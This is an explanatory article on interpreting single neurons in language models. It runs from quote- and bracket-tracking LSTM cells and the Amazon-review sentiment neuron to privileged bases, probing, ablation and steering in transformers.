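# Interpreting single neurons in language models, from LSTM cells to automated explanations

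## What a neuron is in a language model, and what counts as interpreting one

Neuron interpretation is the attempt to work out what individual units inside a neural network respond to and what effect they have. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called weights, come from training on examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it computes thousands of intermediate numbers for every word it processes. Since 2015, researchers have found single numbers among these that rise and fall with something a person can name, such as whether a quotation mark is still open or whether a review is favourable. Most units do not behave like this, at least not obviously. If they did, people could describe a model's computation part by part. Researchers disagree about how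 far it makes sense to study single units.

That disagreement is older than language models. Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a comic story about a surgeon who removed every brain cell that stood for a patient's mother, and "grandmother cell" became the name for a hypothetical neuron that fires only for one person. On the rival view, the brain represents each thing by a pattern across many neurons, and every neuron takes part in many patterns. Recordings were consistent with both views. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in a patient's medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, that responded to different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But they could show each patient only a limited set of pictures, so nobody knows what else would have made the cell respond. Researchers later examined the artificial units in image-recognition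 networks one at a time too. The Distill Circuits project found units in a vision network that respond to curves, while Morcos and colleagues (2018) deleted units from image classifiers and found that units with an obvious meaning mattered no more to accuracy than units without one.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are characters, words or fragments of words depending on the model. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these successive predictions.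 For a text of three tokens $a$, $b$ and $c$ that comes to

$$P(a, b, c) = P(a) \times P(b \mid a) \times P(c \mid a, b)$$

where the upright bar means "given".

The model learns without labels for quotation marks or plural subjects, so a unit that tracks them presumably exists because the information helps with prediction. For example, a closing quotation mark is far more likely when an opening one has already appeared.

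### The LSTM cell

The earliest cases come from long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs, which were a standard design for text before the transformer displaced them. An LSTM goes through a text one token at a time and carries two lists of numbers forward, a memory vector $c_t$ and a hidden vector $h_t$. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, give the update in full. At step $t$ the network multiplies the current input and the previous hidden vector by its weights, and from the result it computes four new vectors. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ have entries between 0 and 1. The fourth vector, $g_t$, holds candidate new contents between −1 and 1. Then

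$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The LSTM's counterpart of a neuron, usually called a cell, is one coordinate of $c_t$.

Karpathy and colleagues remark that it is easy to choose weights by hand for a cell that tracks quotation marks. For example, an opening mark could set the cell's forget gate to 0 and its input gate and candidate to 1, which makes the cell's value 1. At every ordinary character the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the value stays at 1 until the quotation ends. A closing mark sets both gates to 0, which returns the value to 0. The output gate controls whether the rest of the network can read the value at each step. The hidden vector contains tanh(1), about 0.76, when this gate is fully open and 0 when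 it is shut. A researcher who looked only at $h_t$ could therefore miss a value the cell was holding, which is a good reason to look at $\tanh(c_t)$, as Karpathy and colleagues did. In 2015, it was an open question whether training on real text would ever produce such a cell.

### The MLP neuron

Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, keep a separate vector for each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that starts as a vector representing the token and has each layer's output added to it. Attention layers move information between positions. The other layers, called MLPs or feed-forward layers, process each position separately and contain the neurons. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into logits.

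In the plain version, an MLP takes the stream vector $x$ and computes, for each neuron $u$,

$$n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

The product $x \cdot w_{\text{in},u}$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds them up, so it is large when $x$ points in the same direction as the neuron's input weights $w_{\text{in},u}$. The function $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The layer then adds to the stream the sum

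$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}$$

The neuron is $n_u$, the number after the nonlinearity. Researchers say that a neuron "reads" the direction given by its input weights and "writes" the direction given by its output weights $w_{\text{out},u}$. Its activation $n_u$ sets how much it writes.

The MLP's output is a different vector from its neuron activations, with a different number of coordinates. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders (networks that learn a large dictionary of directions to use in place of neurons) treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as the neurons.

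The dot product of a neuron's output weights and the unembedding's column for a token, multiplied by the neuron's activation, is the neuron's direct contribution to that token's logit. If the dot product is 0.3 for "are" and the activation is 2, the neuron raises the logit of "are" by 0.6. Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer, complicates this figure slightly. Neurons in the last MLP layer affect the output only in this direct way, but earlier neurons also affect it through every later layer that reads what they wrote. Neurons cannot each have their own dimension of the stream, because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream connects 100 neurons per dimension in the layers before that point to another 100 per dimension in the layers after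 it.

### Gated neurons

Most recent open models use a variant that Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed. Each neuron has two sets of reading weights, and its activation is a product:

$$n_u = \text{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate},u}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The layer now has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the total size constant. In Llama-family models, the matrices are called gate, up and down. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the layer as $W_{\text{down}}(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x)$, where SiLU is another name for Swish. The neuron is one coordinate of the product inside the outer parentheses, before $W_{\text{down}}$ is applied.

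A ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive, but a gated neuron's can also be negative. With a gate input of 3 and a linear input of 2, a gated neuron's activation is about 5.7, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream. If the linear input is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts that vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) also note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ does not change the neuron's behaviour, so which contexts produce positive activations depends on chance in training. A description based only on the highest activations therefore leaves out the negative ones, which may be just as strong.

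Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. Suppose that a direction in the stream stands for the guess that the next word is "review". A neuron whose input and output weights both point along that direction strengthens the guess, which they call enrichment. If the output weights point the opposite way, the neuron weakens the guess, which they call depletion. In all 12 models, the median similarity between linear input and output weights was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The method has the advantage of needing no text, but for the same reason it cannot establish what the direction stands for.

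### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A neuron is one coordinate of a model's activations, and the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. A map works equally well with a tilted grid, so a town's first coordinate is meaningless unless you know how the grid is oriented. Elhage and colleagues say that a set of activations has a *privileged basis* when something in the architecture encourages features (the properties of the input that the model represents) to line up with the coordinate axes.

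The residual stream has no such thing by construction. Rotate the stream with a rotation matrix $Q$, so that $x$ becomes $xQ$, and replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it by $Q^{\top}W$. As *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) spells out,

$$(xQ)(Q^{\top}W) = xW$$

because $QQ^{\top}$ is the identity matrix, the one that leaves vectors unchanged. Rotate every matrix that writes to the stream as well, and the outputs stay the same. *ARO* (2026) adds the conditions: the rotation has to be the same one in the embeddings, all the layers and the final output matrix, and the normalisation has to be RMSNorm, which only rescales a vector by its overall size. Coordinate 17 of the stream could thus have been a blend of hundreds of others, and the model would have produced the same text.

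The trick fails for the hidden layer of an MLP. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1) before the nonlinearity, ReLU gives (1, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, a rotation before it cannot be undone after it, so the axes on which it acts are special and form a privileged basis. The same reasoning applies to the LSTM, whose gates multiply the memory vector coordinate by coordinate. A privileged basis makes it reasonable to ask what a neuron means, but the answer may not be short, because a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, a hypothesis called superposition.

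Training can make some coordinates of the residual stream special even though the architecture does not. In large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. The outliers remained when they replaced the normalisation with one unaffected by rotation. Rotating a whole trained model barely changed its performance, which counts against rounding error as the cause. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. It learned just as well, but the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates in which the layers compute. Their tentative explanation was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts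 its step size separately for each coordinate. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) still cites that explanation.

Outliers are evidence that training favours certain axes, but much weaker evidence that those axes have meanings we can name. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) uses a different test for privileged axes and finds them in the MLP and attention branches of transformers but not in the residual stream.

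### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose someone claims that a neuron tracks plural subjects. The easiest check is to run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at every token and read the passages where it was highest. This requires no hypothesis, and it is how researchers find most candidates. But these passages are a tiny sample. If the neuron is active on 1% of ten million tokens, the top 20 passages show only 20 of its 100,000 activations. Ferrando and colleagues relay a warning from Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) about "interpretability illusions", in which the middle of a neuron's range can suggest a quite different reading from the top. A list of inputs also doesn't show what the neuron does to the output.

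A probe starts from a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The researcher labels sentences for that property, trains a small classifier to predict the label from the model's activations, and tests it on sentences held back from training. For a single neuron, the classifier is just a threshold on the activation, above which it predicts plural. The test reveals errors that a list of top passages hides, such as plural subjects that don't activate the neuron. A probe on a whole layer may learn the task by itself, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) also trained probes on randomised labels to see how well they do when there is nothing to find. Even an accurate probe on a single neuron establishes only a correlation, since the neuron might respond to a final "s", or the model might never use the information.

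Researchers can test whether the model uses a neuron by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with a constant and comparing the model's output before and after. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some dataset. If a neuron's activation normally lies between 3.5 and 4.5, then 0 is far outside the range that later layers usually receive from it, and any damage to the output may come more from the unusual value than from the loss of information. Mean ablation would set the activation to about 4, which removes only the variation, but the result then depends on the dataset used to compute the average.

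Small effects are hard to interpret, because later parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing component, and another neuron may carry the same information. A large effect shows that the model depends on the neuron, but to show that the label is right, performance should drop mainly on sentences where the number of the subject matters.

One way to measure the effect is the difference between two logits, for instance those of "is" and "are". When there is no obvious pair of words to compare, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For each token, take the logarithm of its old probability divided by its new one; then average these over all tokens, weighting each by its old probability. Say that a model gives "are" 0.8 and "is" 0.2, and that after the ablation it gives each 0.5. The divergence is

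$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.38 - 0.18 \approx 0.19$$

It is 0 when nothing has changed and has no upper limit. It also depends on the order of the two distributions. Moving from the even split to 0.8 and 0.2 gives about 0.22. The figure covers the whole vocabulary but doesn't show whether a given word became more or less likely, so an ablation that made "are" more likely could yield the same number as one that made it less likely.

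Steering sets an activation to a chosen value, instead of removing it, to test whether the neuron pushes the output in the predicted direction. In a transformer, raising a neuron's activation by $\delta$ adds $\delta\, w_{\text{out},u}$ to the residual stream. If a high setting makes the model continue "The parent" with "are", the claim about plural subjects has passed a test that neither top passages nor a probe could provide. The same procedure works with directions that are not neurons. Ferrando and colleagues describe an experiment by Tigges and colleagues (2023) in which subtracting multiples of a sentiment direction from the stream was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. However, a setting far above anything that ordinary text produces can change the output dramatically without showing what the neuron contributes when its activation is not altered.

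## Cells that track quotation marks, brackets and line length in character-level LSTMs

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs only to predict the next character and found that some of their cells tracked quotation marks. One training text was Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of ordinary prose with almost no markup. The other was the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters with many brackets, indents and comments. The networks had one to three layers. The single-layer LSTMs had 64, 128, 256 or 512 cells, or about 50,000 to 1.3 million weights. For comparison, the team also trained plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM.

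"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" shows a cell's activity by colouring each character of a passage according to the value of $\tanh(c)$, from red at −1 to blue at +1. In the best networks, the values of some cells closely followed the structure of the text. One cell was on inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and fell slowly with every character until the next line break. In the Linux kernel code, some cells were on inside comments and strings or inside the brackets after an `if`, and one grew stronger with deeper indentation.

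The cell that tracks quotation marks is the most convincing example. Training passed error signals back through only 100 characters, so it could not directly teach the network to connect two marks further apart than that. Yet the cell kept its value through a quotation of about 230 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells form on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones. A cell that held its value until a closing mark arrived would generalize in this way.

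Most cells could not be interpreted this way. The only estimate of how many could be comes from Karpathy's essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), published a few weeks before the paper. He put the share at about 5% but did not say what counted as interpretable. In a network like the one he trained on Shakespeare, with three layers of 512 cells, 5% would be about 77 cells.

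The essay also describes cells in a network trained on Wikipedia's raw text, where double square brackets mark a link. One cell turned on inside web addresses, and another inside the double brackets. The bracket cell turned on only after the second bracket, so Karpathy guessed that some other cell was counting them. A third cell's activation changed steadily from one end of the link to the other. He called his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the network's state is large and mostly spread over many cells.

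### Gates and closing braces

As a check that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of a passage, Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9 on test text. Several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so they kept most of their old value at nearly every step. No cell had a forget gate that was almost always below 0.1, as a cell without memory would. In the first layer, the gates mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.9, and the researchers could not explain why.

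A forget gate above 0.9 does not guarantee long memory. A cell that writes nothing new keeps only 10% of its value after 230 characters if the gate is at 0.99, and 79% if it is at 0.999. So a quotation cell must either keep its gate very close to 1 or repeatedly rewrite its value, and the statistics are not enough to tell which it does.

To test whether any of this memory helps prediction, the team compared the LSTMs with a 20-gram model, which predicts the next character from how often it followed the previous 20 in the training text. The best LSTMs gave more probability to the characters that actually came next, and so had a lower test loss, at 1.082 against 1.195 on *War and Peace* and 0.840 against 0.889 on the kernel. In the novel, the LSTM was markedly better at predicting the carriage return, which comes about every 70 characters. On the kernel, its advantage was largest on the characters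 that structure a program, such as brackets and whitespace.

"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" looks most closely at the closing brace, which ends a block of code and can come hundreds of characters after the opening one. The paper groups closing braces by this distance and compares the average probability that an LSTM and a 20-gram model gave to the brace. The LSTM did better at every distance. Its lead grew with distance up to about 60 characters and then stayed roughly constant, which may mean that the LSTM had trouble keeping track of braces beyond that point.

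This is good evidence that the network uses information from further back than 20 characters. It is weaker evidence that the network tracks brackets, because kernel programmers indent their code by block, so a network could predict many closing braces from the indentation of recent lines without storing the opening brace. Similarly, the indentation cell's colouring would look much the same if the cell tracked nested braces. Running the network on badly indented code would show which of the two the cell tracks.

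Long-range tracking also accounted for little of the improvement in larger networks. The best LSTM had 26 times as many weights as a small one and made about 44,000 fewer errors on the test text from *War and Peace*, where an error means giving the correct character a probability below 0.5. An n-gram model using at most the last nine characters could have fixed about 36,000 of those 44,000 errors.

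### A cell as a counter

Tracking quotation marks takes only an on/off value, but nested brackets require a count. The LSTM update from the previous section can produce one. Suppose that the forget gate and input gate are both 1, and that the candidate $g$ is near +1 for "(", near −1 for ")" and 0 for anything else. The update then becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} + g_t$, and a cell that starts at 0 reads the string "((a))" like this:

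| Character | $g_t$ | $c_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 1 |
| ( | +1 | 2 |
| a | 0 | 2 |
| ) | −1 | 1 |
| ) | −1 | 0 |

But the rest of the network receives this count only after it passes through tanh. With the output gate fully open, depths 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.762, 0.964, 0.995 and 0.999. Opening the first bracket therefore raises the output by 0.762, while going from three open brackets to four raises it by only about 0.004, which later weights would have to amplify greatly to use. In the coloured text, depths three and four would appear as the same blue.

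Smaller steps would make the depths easier to distinguish. If the input gate is 0.2 instead of 1, the same four depths come out as 0.197, 0.380, 0.537 and 0.664. But the network would have to set the gate to 0.2 precisely every time, whereas any strongly positive or negative input to the gate brings it close to 1 or 0. For many purposes, the compression does no harm. For example, determining whether a closing bracket is possible only requires distinguishing a depth of zero from all other depths.

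Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, turned this construction into a general result. They considered networks that, like real ones, store numbers with limited precision and take one step per token. Such an LSTM can use several cells as counters, which it can increment, decrement, reset to zero and compare with zero. It cannot reliably compare two counters with each other, because of the same flattening by tanh. A GRU cannot count without limit in a single coordinate, because each new value is a weighted average of the old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, and so stays in that range.

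They then trained LSTMs and GRUs with only ten coordinates to recognise two artificial languages. Strings in the first are a run of *a*s followed by equally many *b*s, and the second adds an equal run of *c*s, which requires two counters. Training strings had runs of up to 100 in the two-letter language and 50 in the three-letter one. The LSTM still worked well on runs of up to 256 and 100, respectively. The GRU failed within its training range and began accepting strings with one extra *b* once runs were longer than 38. On 1,000 test strings per language, the LSTM was right 100% of the time in the two-letter language and 98.6% in the three-letter one, compared with 87.0% and 86.9% for the GRU.

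In plots of the ten LSTM coordinates for the two-letter language, a coordinate counts by rising through the *a*s and falling through the *b*s, even on a misclassified string with runs of 1,000 letters. Weiss and colleagues trace the failures to gates that are not quite fully open. If each *a* adds 0.99 and each *b* removes 0.98, for example, the counter is at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, and the network behaves as if one more *b* were due. The LSTM did begin to accept strings with an extra *b* when the runs became too long, so describing the cell as a slightly inexact counter predicts the kind of mistake the network makes as well as its successes.

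These networks were tiny and the task was only counting, so the result shows that training can produce counters but gives little evidence of how common they are in networks trained on real text. The best GRU in the 2015 experiments had a slightly lower loss on kernel code than the best LSTM, 0.829 against 0.840. Unlimited counting probably helps little because real programs seldom nest deeply.

### Checking a cell against other passages

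A coloured passage suggests a hypothesis about a cell, which can then be tested on other text. *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) presents a visual tool for this. The user highlights a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, and the tool finds all the cells that stay above the threshold throughout the phrase. The user can also require that the cells be below it just before or just after. The tool then searches a large body of text for other stretches where the same cells are on, ranks them by how many of the cells they share and displays the top 50. It can also show labels such as parts of speech alongside the matches, which helps the user see whether they have something in common.

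Strobelt and colleagues first trained an LSTM on an artificial language of brackets nested up to four deep, with digits that give the current depth. When they selected a stretch at depth four, several cells switched on together, and the other stretches that matched this pattern were also at depth four. A cell that detects only depth four could produce this result, but so could a cell that counts depth. The counter with steps of 0.2 has an output of 0.537 at depth three and 0.664 at depth four, so a threshold of 0.6 would make it look like a depth-four detector. A cell's values at the other depths would show whether it is a detector or a counter.

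Strobelt and colleagues also trained a two-layer network on a standard collection of newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", the tool returned only other noun phrases, which started with different words. They could not confirm with the tool that the network distinguished noun phrases from verb phrases, so they tested this separately. They recorded which cells were on for every noun and verb phrase in a labelled set and found that patterns across many cells separated the two types. Single cells with a clear meaning were rare in text, except for those that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Single cells were much easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from pop and rock songs, where some stayed on from the start of a familiar progression until it resolved.

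Two teams with different networks found individual cells that track nearly the same few properties. Quotes and brackets are unusual because a single character marks exactly where they begin and end, and perhaps only properties like this are tracked by a single cell.

### What the 2015 evidence leaves open

Karpathy and colleagues chose their cells by eye. A person who looks through hundreds of cells, with no description fixed in advance, will find some that seem to match something in a coloured passage, and these matches can be misleading. The risk is fairly small for the quotation cell, since it would be a strange coincidence for a cell to switch at both marks and hold steady for 230 characters in between. It is larger for cells that vary gradually. The line-length cell, for example, could be counting characters or words, which increase together in most prose. Nobody reported testing the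 quotation cell on held-out text, which would have shown how often it was wrong.

They also didn't ablate any of the cells. The comparison with the 20-gram model measures the whole network, so its result would have been the same if the quotation cell had only copied information that other cells used to predict the closing mark. They could have tested for this by holding the cell at zero and checking whether closing quotation marks became less likely. Researchers ran tests of this kind on LSTM units for grammatical number a few years later.

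Later work on transformers returned to the same tasks, with mixed results for single units. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a model trained with most of its weights forced to zero. When it processes nested lists, an attention head averages the output of an "open bracket detector" over the text so far and writes the result to one coordinate of the residual stream, whose size encodes the depth. Because the value is an average, the same depth should produce a smaller number in a longer text, and inputs designed to exploit this weakness caused errors in both the sparse model and ordinary dense models of similar ability. The same sparse model also has neurons that detect quotation marks, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives separate descriptions of a neuron's individual input weights. But sparse training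 encourages such simple structure, so neither finding shows that ordinary models are organised the same way.

Evidence from an ordinary model suggests that line length is tracked across several dimensions rather than by a single cell. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. They found that the number of characters so far in a line corresponds to a position along a curve that bends through the model's activations. Such a curve can keep neighbouring counts distinct without any coordinate growing very large. This avoids the problem with passing a counter through a tanh, which squeezes large values together. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports an ablation in a small transformer trained to predict line breaks. Removing the few dimensions that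 hold the character count had no effect early in training, but affected predictions more and more as the curve formed.

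## The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a single LSTM cell that separates favourable reviews from unfavourable ones almost as accurately as the network's whole state. It does so even though praise, unlike a quotation, has no punctuation to mark where it begins. The cell got its name from OpenAI's post announcing the result, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017).

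The network's only task was to predict the next byte, which in plain English text means the next character. It trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes. It had one layer of 4,096 cells, eight times as many as the widest layers in the 2015 experiments. Radford and colleagues used a multiplicative LSTM because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM. Before computing the gates, this variant rescales the previous hidden vector by numbers that depend on the current character. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

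### How a penalty singled out one cell

To build a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues left the trained network as it was, ran it over labelled reviews and recorded the value of every cell after the last character. They then fitted a logistic regression to these values:

$$P(\text{positive}) = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_i w_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the final value of cell $i$ after a tanh, $w_i$ is the weight the classifier gives it, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The fit minimises the prediction errors plus an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty grows at the same rate whether a weight starts at zero or is already large, so a cell gets a weight of exactly 0 if using it would reduce the errors by less than it adds to the penalty. The team used the penalty because it gave better results with few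 labelled examples. According to OpenAI, the team then noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few cells, and that one of them was highly predictive by itself.

An L1 penalty also hides redundancy. Suppose that two cells follow sentiment perfectly, one moving between −0.8 and 0.8 and the other between −0.2 and 0.2. To add 2 to the sum, the classifier needs a weight of 2.5 on the first cell or 10 on the second. The penalty favors smaller weights, so the classifier will use the first cell and ignore the second, although either would be enough. A short list of weights therefore identifies the cells that need the smallest weights, but the ignored cells may contain the same information.

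Radford and colleagues tested the cell by itself on IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews. A threshold on its final value classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 cells. A histogram of the cell's final values had two clearly separated humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive reviews. The researchers inferred that this one number held almost all the sentiment information the model retained.

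The cell's value also changed sensibly within a review, shifting sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous". In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

Finally, the team had the network generate reviews while holding the cell at 1 or −1 at every step. At 1, the published samples are mostly praise, such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, they contain complaints, but some also include praise. One begins "Great little item" and then describes how hard it was to put on a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest that the training data may be responsible, since five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one.

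They did not score the samples or force other cells for comparison, so the experiment shows that the cell influences the text but not how strongly. The forced values may also have been extreme. The code for Wolfram's *Sentiment Language Model Trained on Amazon Product Review Data*, a port of the released network, colours this cell's output on a scale of only −0.1 to 0.1. The network also reads back what it has written, so a few words of forced praise would have affected other cells, which could then have helped keep the review positive.

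### What remained without the cell

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether the sentiment information was really confined to one cell. They took the released network, deleted the sentiment neuron from the list of final values and trained a new classifier on the other 4,095. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on all the cells and on the sentiment neuron alone. They used IMDB and three collections of short texts: the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (MR) and customer reviews (CR). The percentages of correct classifications were:

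| Cells available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. On all four collections, the classifier without the neuron was more accurate than the one that used only the neuron. The neuron also seems to capture less of the full state's sentiment information on short texts, where using it alone lowered accuracy by about three points. Radford and colleagues had compared it with the full state on IMDB, where the gap is smallest.

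Donnelly and Roegiest add that the sentiment neuron can make a classifier worse, because accuracy on SST rose by 0.11 percentage points when they deleted it. That is about two sentences in a test set of roughly 2,000, so the rise could easily be chance.

Donnelly and Roegiest also used SST to train 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly drawn cells. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of the distribution, though it is remarkable that a single cell came close to 100 others combined. A random draw of 100 cells includes the sentiment neuron only about 2% of the time, so its presence cannot explain the result. The experiment supports their conclusion that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the cell.

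The original inference is mistaken because the gap of 0.58 points on IMDB measures only how much the other cells add once the classifier already has the sentiment neuron. They could add little and still carry the same information, just as reading ten thermometers in a room is barely more accurate than reading one, even though all ten work. To measure how much sentiment information the other cells contain, you have to train a classifier without the sentiment neuron.

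Donnelly and Roegiest also tested what the final state represents by adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence. This reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all the cells from 91.76% to 52.17%. One added word barely mattered in the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to 50.30%. A classifier that used each cell's average over the whole text was hardly affected. The final state apparently reflects the most recent words far more than the review as a whole. Donnelly and Roegiest did not repeat the test with the sentiment neuron alone, but Radford and colleagues had described that cell as a running estimate of local sentiment, which seems a better label than "the sentiment of the review".

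### Reading a cell and depending on it

A two-cell network shows how these findings fit together. Suppose the cells' values, $a$ and $b$, are both 1 in a favourable review and −1 in an unfavourable one, and the logit of "great" minus the logit of "awful" is $2a + b$. In a favourable review the difference is 3, so the model gives "great" a probability of about 95% if these are the only two options.

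A classifier can read the sentiment perfectly from $a$, and just as well from $b$ if $a$ is deleted. Forcing $a$ to −1 changes the difference to −1, which makes "awful" more likely than "great". Setting $a$ to 0 leaves a difference of 1, so "great" still has a probability of about 73%. Forcing $a$ therefore reverses the output, but the model can produce the right word without it. If the difference were $3b$ instead, a classifier could still read the sentiment from $a$ just as easily, but changing $a$ would not affect the output.

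Neither team ablated the sentiment neuron while the network was processing reviews, so neither measured how much the network's predictions depend on it. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the cell only from the classifier's input, after the network had processed the whole review. By then the cell's output had already influenced the other cells at every step, so some of the sentiment information the researchers found in other cells may have come from it. Their result shows that the information exists in several places at the end of a review, but not that the network could have computed the sentiment without this cell.

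### Why one cell carried so much

Other training runs produced similar cells. The 2018 version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* describes a second network that differed only in how its weights were parameterised. Its best single cell reached 92.42% on IMDB. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) trained the same design at NVIDIA on the same reviews, in as little as four hours with 128 processors. Their full-state classifiers came close to the original accuracy, though the fastest run did somewhat worse. They did not analyse single cells in that paper, but Donnelly and Roegiest report that both NVIDIA's network and their own had a strongly predictive cell with the opposite sign, so that high values meant negative sentiment. The sign depends on chance in training, as it does for gated neurons.

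Radford and colleagues left open why the information was so concentrated in one cell, but they offered two guesses. First, sentiment may be unusually useful for predicting reviews because it affects word choice throughout. They thought it unrealistic to expect the same from a network trained on novels. Second, an LSTM's gates act on each coordinate separately, which may encourage the network to represent a property in a single cell.

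Working byte by byte may also have contributed. A 20-word sentence takes around 100 steps, so the network has to retain information about an opinion through many updates, and a cell that changes slowly is one way to do that. But nobody has tested this explanation against the others. All the reproductions kept the multiplicative LSTM, the bytes and the Amazon reviews, so they don't show which of these mattered. An informative experiment would change one at a time, for example by training the same network on novels.

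A later search in a different kind of model gave a less concentrated result. *BARTSmiles* (2022) trained a transformer on written descriptions of molecules and applied the same L1 method to the average output of the last layer. On one task from ClinTox, a collection of data on drugs, the best coordinate scored 0.77, and seven coordinates together scored 0.987. The score is the probability of ranking a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. These are coordinates of a layer's output, not neurons in the MLP's hidden layer, and the task is unrelated to sentiment, so the comparison gives little evidence about what caused the original result.

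### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

In ordinary text transformers, researchers have found sentiment along a direction that combines many coordinates. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly available models. They wrote short film reviews from a template, using positive or negative adjectives, and recorded the residual stream at each adjective. The simplest of their five methods for finding the direction subtracts the average vector for negative adjectives from the average for positive ones. All five methods gave similar directions, and none of these lay along just a few coordinates. One would expect this, because the architecture does not single out any coordinates of the residual stream.

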